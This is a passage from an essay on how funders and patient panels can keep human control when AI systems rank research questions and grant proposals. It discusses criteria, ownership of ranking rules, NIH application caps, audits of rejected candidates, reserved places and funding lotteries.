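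The panel could replace "social merit" with "hours of treatment saved" and "years of life gained", weighted separately. Its members would then have to debate the trade-off that divides them, which is worth their time. To test the wording, each member could score the same 30 questions alone. If their scores on a criterion differ widely, they have not yet agreed what it means, and no model can apply it faithfully. Agreement among several models would be less reassuring than agreement among members, because the models may all tend to treat "benefit" as survival.

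A panel could also divide the budget, for example 40% to lighter treatment, 40% to longer life and 20% to everything else, and let AI rank the candidates within each category. A shortlist of 25 would then have ten places for each of the first two categories and five for the third. Even if the AI scored survival research much higher, research on lighter treatment would keep its ten places. Dividing the budget also forces people to choose, because the shares have to add up to 100%. The 16 routes of the Dutch research agenda didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so nobody had to say which of them should get less.

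Within a category, though, the model might be picking ten questions out of several thousand. Someone also has to assign each question to a category. Researchers have already fitted favourite projects to broad priorities, and AI will make it easier to describe almost any drug trial as a step towards lighter treatment.

### Owners, records and the power to refuse

DeBardeleben points out that a priority written into a ranking rule can affect an entire research programme. He wants the institution to name an owner for each rule and to log every revision, whether new findings or a clash of priorities prompted it. For a funder's filter, a useful record would include the wording of the criteria, their weights, the version of the model and the number of candidates each criterion removed. The version matters because a supplier's update to the model may change the ranking even if nobody at the funder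 altered the rule.

A filter on research proposals can be unpopular even when it has an owner. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of medical research, has started using a text-analysis tool to check whether grant proposals fit its priorities. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, lists "racism", "gender" and "vaccination refusal" among the terms the tool looks for. Some flagged proposals wait while researchers rework them.

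If NIH's leaders chose those terms, they made the judgment themselves rather than leaving it to software. Someone who wants research on why people refuse vaccines may dislike the result as much as if an AI had chosen it, but knows whom to hold responsible. Making people responsible for a decision keeps it under human control, but doesn't ensure that they are the right people to make it or that they want what patients want.

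Heidari and Mohseni propose that a named person must answer for each chosen question, but this rule also depends on who that person is. They give authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research to the public, affected communities and the institutions that represent them. Researchers keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation, and the two groups sometimes have to decide together. Someone entitled to speak for patients therefore needs the power to refuse a question on a list of patient priorities, even if a scientist has signed the list.

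Outsiders can't easily tell whether a research director uses the power to refuse AI recommendations. A director who has approved 200 in a row may have an excellent filter, or may have stopped reading them. The funder could find out by planting a few deliberately poor candidates on the shortlist. If the director had even a 50% chance of catching each one, five planted candidates would all get through only about 3% of the time. Refusing also has to be practical. A director who must spend the budget by the end of the year will rarely refuse a project unless another is ready to replace it.

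DeBardeleben suggests stating which actions autonomous AI agents may only recommend, which they may take with approval and which they may take alone. Consequential actions would have a named owner even if no person chose the steps that led to them. Checking every step would use up most of the time that agents save, so he wants the system to identify the decisions that need a person and explain why. But such a system also filters what people see, so the rules for flagging decisions need an owner as much as the rules for ranking questions do.

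These rules would be hardest to keep in an emergency. Heidari and Mohseni's "urgent-need track", an exception for emergencies, would let researchers hand investigation and interpretation wholly to AI. It suspends only the requirement that people understand the work as it proceeds. People still have to direct the work, so even in an epidemic a funder would have to say who chose the questions.

The track also requires democratic agreement, which could be difficult to get quickly. A funder would probably have to decide in advance who may declare an emergency and when it ends, because an exception without an end date could easily become the norm.

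### Limiting how many proposals people submit

NIH has already tried to reduce the number of proposals. In a Federal Register policy notice, NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, not counting training and conference grants. It also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

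NIH's cap of six applications a year directly affects very few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. The University of California, Davis counted about two dozen such investigators on its staff in the 2025 financial year.

That is 13 in every 1,000 applicants. A cap limits how many applications one person can send, but it does little about a small increase from everyone else. If each of the 13 had sent ten applications, the cap would remove 52, but if the other 987 each used AI to write one more, the total would still rise by 935.

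A year later, NIH was receiving more applications than ever. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 advisory council. More than 35,000 were already under review for January 2027, before the deadlines for small-business grants had passed. The number might have been higher without the cap, so these figures don't show that it failed. A government shutdown in late 2025 also disrupted reviews, which makes the totals harder to interpret. The notice does not mention the cap or separate its effect from the shutdown's.

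To cope with the overload, most NIH committees will now discuss 30–35% of their applications instead of about half. If all committees did so, they would discuss 10,500 to 12,250 of 35,000 applications, down from about 17,500. A committee can vote to label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and NIH will still consider those applications for funding, so some projects may receive public money without any committee discussing them.

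People still do this filtering. Three reviewers write a critique of every application, and NIH prohibits reviewers from using AI for their critiques. The ban protects human judgment, but it keeps reviewing as slow as before while AI can speed up the writing of applications. Heidari and Mohseni expect the same problem at journals and conferences, and conclude that preserving human review will require limits on how many papers each author may submit.

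A limit on applications can also shift filtering from the funder to applicants. A researcher who used to send 40 applications but can now send only six may well ask an AI system which six to send. The funder can inspect its own filter but not one on an applicant's computer. Still, a researcher who puts their name to six applications has more reason to read them than one who sends 40.

Caps are harder to apply to open surveys. NIH knows who its applicants are, but people running a patient survey can't easily tell 100 patients from one person with a language model and 100 email addresses. The Australian cancer partnership let each person submit up to five questions, but that limit works only if someone checks that the people are real. But strict checks could put off patients who don't want to give their name and diagnosis.

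### Checking what the filter rejected

Most evidence on how well reviewers' scores predict success comes from funded projects. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, explains that this evidence can't show whether a funder chose well, because nobody observes what the rejected projects would have achieved. A funder that judges its AI filter only by the shortlist has the same problem, since every question on the shortlist could be good even if the filter dropped better ones.

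The panel could read a random sample of the rejected candidates. If it reads 300 of the 9,975 and finds none worth shortlisting, up to about 1% of all the rejects may still be good enough. That is about 100 candidates, four times the 25 on the shortlist.

The panel would have to read more than 1,100 rejects and find no good candidates to be 95% confident that the filter had missed fewer than 25. At two minutes each, that is about a week's work for one person. The panel would probably find some, though. Three good candidates in a sample of 300 would suggest about 100 among all the rejects. Adding those three to the shortlist would leave the other 97 or so rejected, so the panel would need to change the filter and run it again.

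A blind comparison would give the panel more information for its time. The organisers would mix the 25 shortlisted questions with 25 rejects drawn at random, then ask members to rate all 50 without knowing which were which. In the normal model used earlier for filters, the shortlisted questions should score higher on average by

3.1 × *r*

standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between the filter's scores and the panel's ratings. If the gap is 1.55, for example, *r* is about 0.5. With 50 questions the estimate would be accurate to roughly 0.2 either way, which is enough to tell a good filter from a useless one. It would take each member less than two hours.

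The members should not know which questions the filter rejected, because that could sway them, as AI recommendations swayed the screeners in the MIT Solve experiment. The comparison also measures what members think before they talk to one another. Repeating it with a few questions after the workshop would show whether discussion had moved their views further from the filter's decisions.

Outsiders can rarely compare funded proposals with rejected ones, because funders usually keep unsuccessful applications confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) needed confidential proposals from two large American universities to make this comparison in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*. When an AI system writes the candidate proposals for a panel, there is no applicant to protect, so a charity could publish all of them. DeBardeleben also proposes keeping records of rejected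 and failed experiments in automated laboratories, partly so that later systems don't repeat them.

### Reserved places and lotteries

If an audit shows that a filter undervalues some kinds of question, a funder could reserve places on the list for them. Qian and colleagues give a reason to do this even when people make the decisions. They estimated how much of each proposal's abstract AI had written, then compared proposals by the same researcher. Those with more AI-written text were more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low AI use. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the other large US funder in the study, showed no such difference. The comparison doesn't prove that AI use caused either effect, but a funder that wants unusual research should not assume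 that it will be proposed and funded without reserved places.

How a funder fills the reserved places makes a large difference. In the normal model, with 10,000 candidates and *r* at 0.5, the filter's top 25 have an average panel rating of 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. If the filter picks only 20 and the other five are drawn at random from the rejects, the average falls by nearly a fifth, to 1.27, and each reject has only about one chance in 2,000 of being drawn. Even if trials of stopping treatment made up a tenth of the rejects, five random draws would include at least one only 41% of the time.

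It would therefore be more effective to reserve places for kinds of question that the filter is known to undervalue. DeBardeleben compares this with genetic algorithms, computer searches that "breed" better solutions from earlier ones and can settle on a mediocre answer if they discard alternatives too early. But the people choosing which kinds to protect need to know the filter's weaknesses, whereas a random draw may reveal one that nobody had suspected.

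Another option is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer a ticket in one of its programmes since 2017, and NSF has proposed trials. The idea is that averaging scores favours proposals nobody dislikes, and a lone supporter may have noticed something the others missed.

Wang tested that reasoning on 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Each rule picked extra papers equal to 10% of the number the conference had accepted that year, and Wang checked how often other researchers later cited them. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn by lottery. The rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than the lottery papers.

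So a conference with a few more places should probably give them to the runners-up, if it wants papers that people cite. The study is limited as evidence about golden tickets because nobody used a real ticket, Wang found no citation record for three in ten of the rejected papers, and average citations are a poor guide to the rare breakthroughs that tickets are supposed to rescue. Citations also measure what interests researchers, not what a patient panel is trying to find out. Runners-up on an AI system's ranking would also share that system's blind spots, whereas those in Wang's study reflected the judgments of several human reviewers.

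Lotteries avoid blind spots, at least among the proposals that enter the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that have drawn lots among all proposals above a quality threshold, including the European Research Council and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. One argument for doing so is that panels are inconsistent near the cut-off, so choosing by lot may lose little. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, which found that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers.

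The British Academy has used a partial lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. About 60% of applications pass its quality check and enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change probably came from who applied. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women submitted one in six approved proposals before it introduced a partial lottery. Afterwards they submitted one in four, which matched their share of applications.

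A German foundation for innovation in higher education went further and drew lots before anyone reviewed the proposals. The programme funds new ideas for universities, not research as such, but it shows how a lottery can be used when there are too many applications to review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short project descriptions, of which 5,792 were eligible. It drew 500, invited full proposals from those applicants and funded 152. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the process cost €4.2 million in applicants', reviewers' and staff time. Asking everyone for a full proposal would have cost about €13.1 million, based on how many applicants said they would have written one.

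Women received 38% of the grants in the year before the lottery and about 47% in the two years after it began. But the lottery replaced a first-come, first-served system, so the increase is weak evidence about how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review. Applicants were split almost evenly over whether they preferred the lottery or a conventional process, but most thought the conventional process was fairer.

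They had some reason to, because more than nine in ten eligible ideas were eliminated without a reviewer reading them, as happens to candidates that an AI filter drops. Unlike an AI filter, a lottery doesn't assess significance, so nobody can mistake its result for a judgment about what matters. But a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one, an objection that *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* also raises against lotteries among proposals above a threshold.

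Lotteries would be harder to run if AI could write proposals quickly. The short descriptions in the German scheme took applicants and their collaborators almost 11 hours on average, which discourages careless entries. If a language model can write a description in a minute, a person could enter hundreds of times and win far more often than someone who enters once. Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round after it introduced the draw, so a lottery may attract more proposals even without AI. A funder that uses a lottery would also need to cap entries.

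### Slowing the supply

In July 2026, the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for automated AI development to slow down. The letter is about AI research, but a similar slowdown in other fields could in principle give people time to discuss what AI systems propose.

If 1,000 candidates arrive per round and a panel can discuss 25, the supply would have to fall by 97.5% to remove the need for any filter. Halving the supply would still leave 475 candidates that the panel can't discuss. But one person can read 500 short summaries in about two days, so the panel might then manage without an AI filter.

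A panel that commissions its own candidate questions can ask for 25 instead of 10,000, but the AI system may then do the filtering before anyone sees the list. Co-Scientist, for example, compares and discards many hypotheses before it reports the best ones. To know what the system left out, the panel would have to ask for all the candidates the system considered, or at least a random sample.

Companies could also keep generating results at full speed but publish them more slowly. OpenAI released 372 families of mathematical results in one day. At ten a month, the release would have taken just over three years, and specialists would have had time to read each batch. OpenAI would then have decided which results mathematicians saw first, unless it had let them set the order. Holding back a correct result also harms people who could use it, and the harm would be much greater for a medical treatment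 than for most theorems.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that the scientific community's norms do not bind AI companies as they do universities. They judge a company by whether it helps people understand the results, for example by releasing machine-checkable proofs and funding work to explain them. They also want publicly governed or open models for science, because a few suppliers' design choices could make some questions easier to pursue than others. A patient group could find out how a public model ranked candidates for research, though the model would not reduce the number of candidates.

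### Which rules prevent de facto delegation?

A cap or a slowdown gives people more time but doesn't change what happens to the candidates that still go through a filter. The other rules address different conditions of the test.

| | Do people endorse the criteria? | Does it show whether another filter would matter? | Can people contest an exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel sets criteria and budget shares | Yes, if the wording is specific | No | No |
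| Ranking rule has an owner and a public record | Yes, if the owner understands and approves it | No | Only if the owner must hear appeals |
| Named person can refuse a chosen question | No | No | No |
| Cap on applications | No | No | No |
| Audit of rejects | No | Yes, if it includes a second filter | Yes, if people can restore candidates |
| Reserved places or a lottery | Yes, for those places | No | Only if people can nominate candidates for the places |
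| Slower generation | No | No | No |

The power to refuse is less useful here than its prominence in proposals for human control suggests. It lets people reject bad questions that the AI system selected, but not recover good ones that the system left out, so people also need the power to restore those.

Under the test, a panel avoids de facto delegation if it has endorsed specific criteria. This protection is also the easiest to fake, since a panel can approve a page of criteria in five minutes and a model can then apply them in ways the panel never imagined. An audit makes this harder to hide because it compares what the model did with what people say they want. Without agreed criteria, though, the audit's readers have no common standard for deciding which rejections were mistakes.

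A small charity could combine the two. The panel would need about two days to discuss its criteria, and one person could read 300 rejected questions in ten hours. If the charity also reserved five of its 25 places for questions that patients wanted to restore, someone whose question the filter had dropped could argue for it before the workshop. Patients would need a searchable list of the rejected questions and enough notice to read it.
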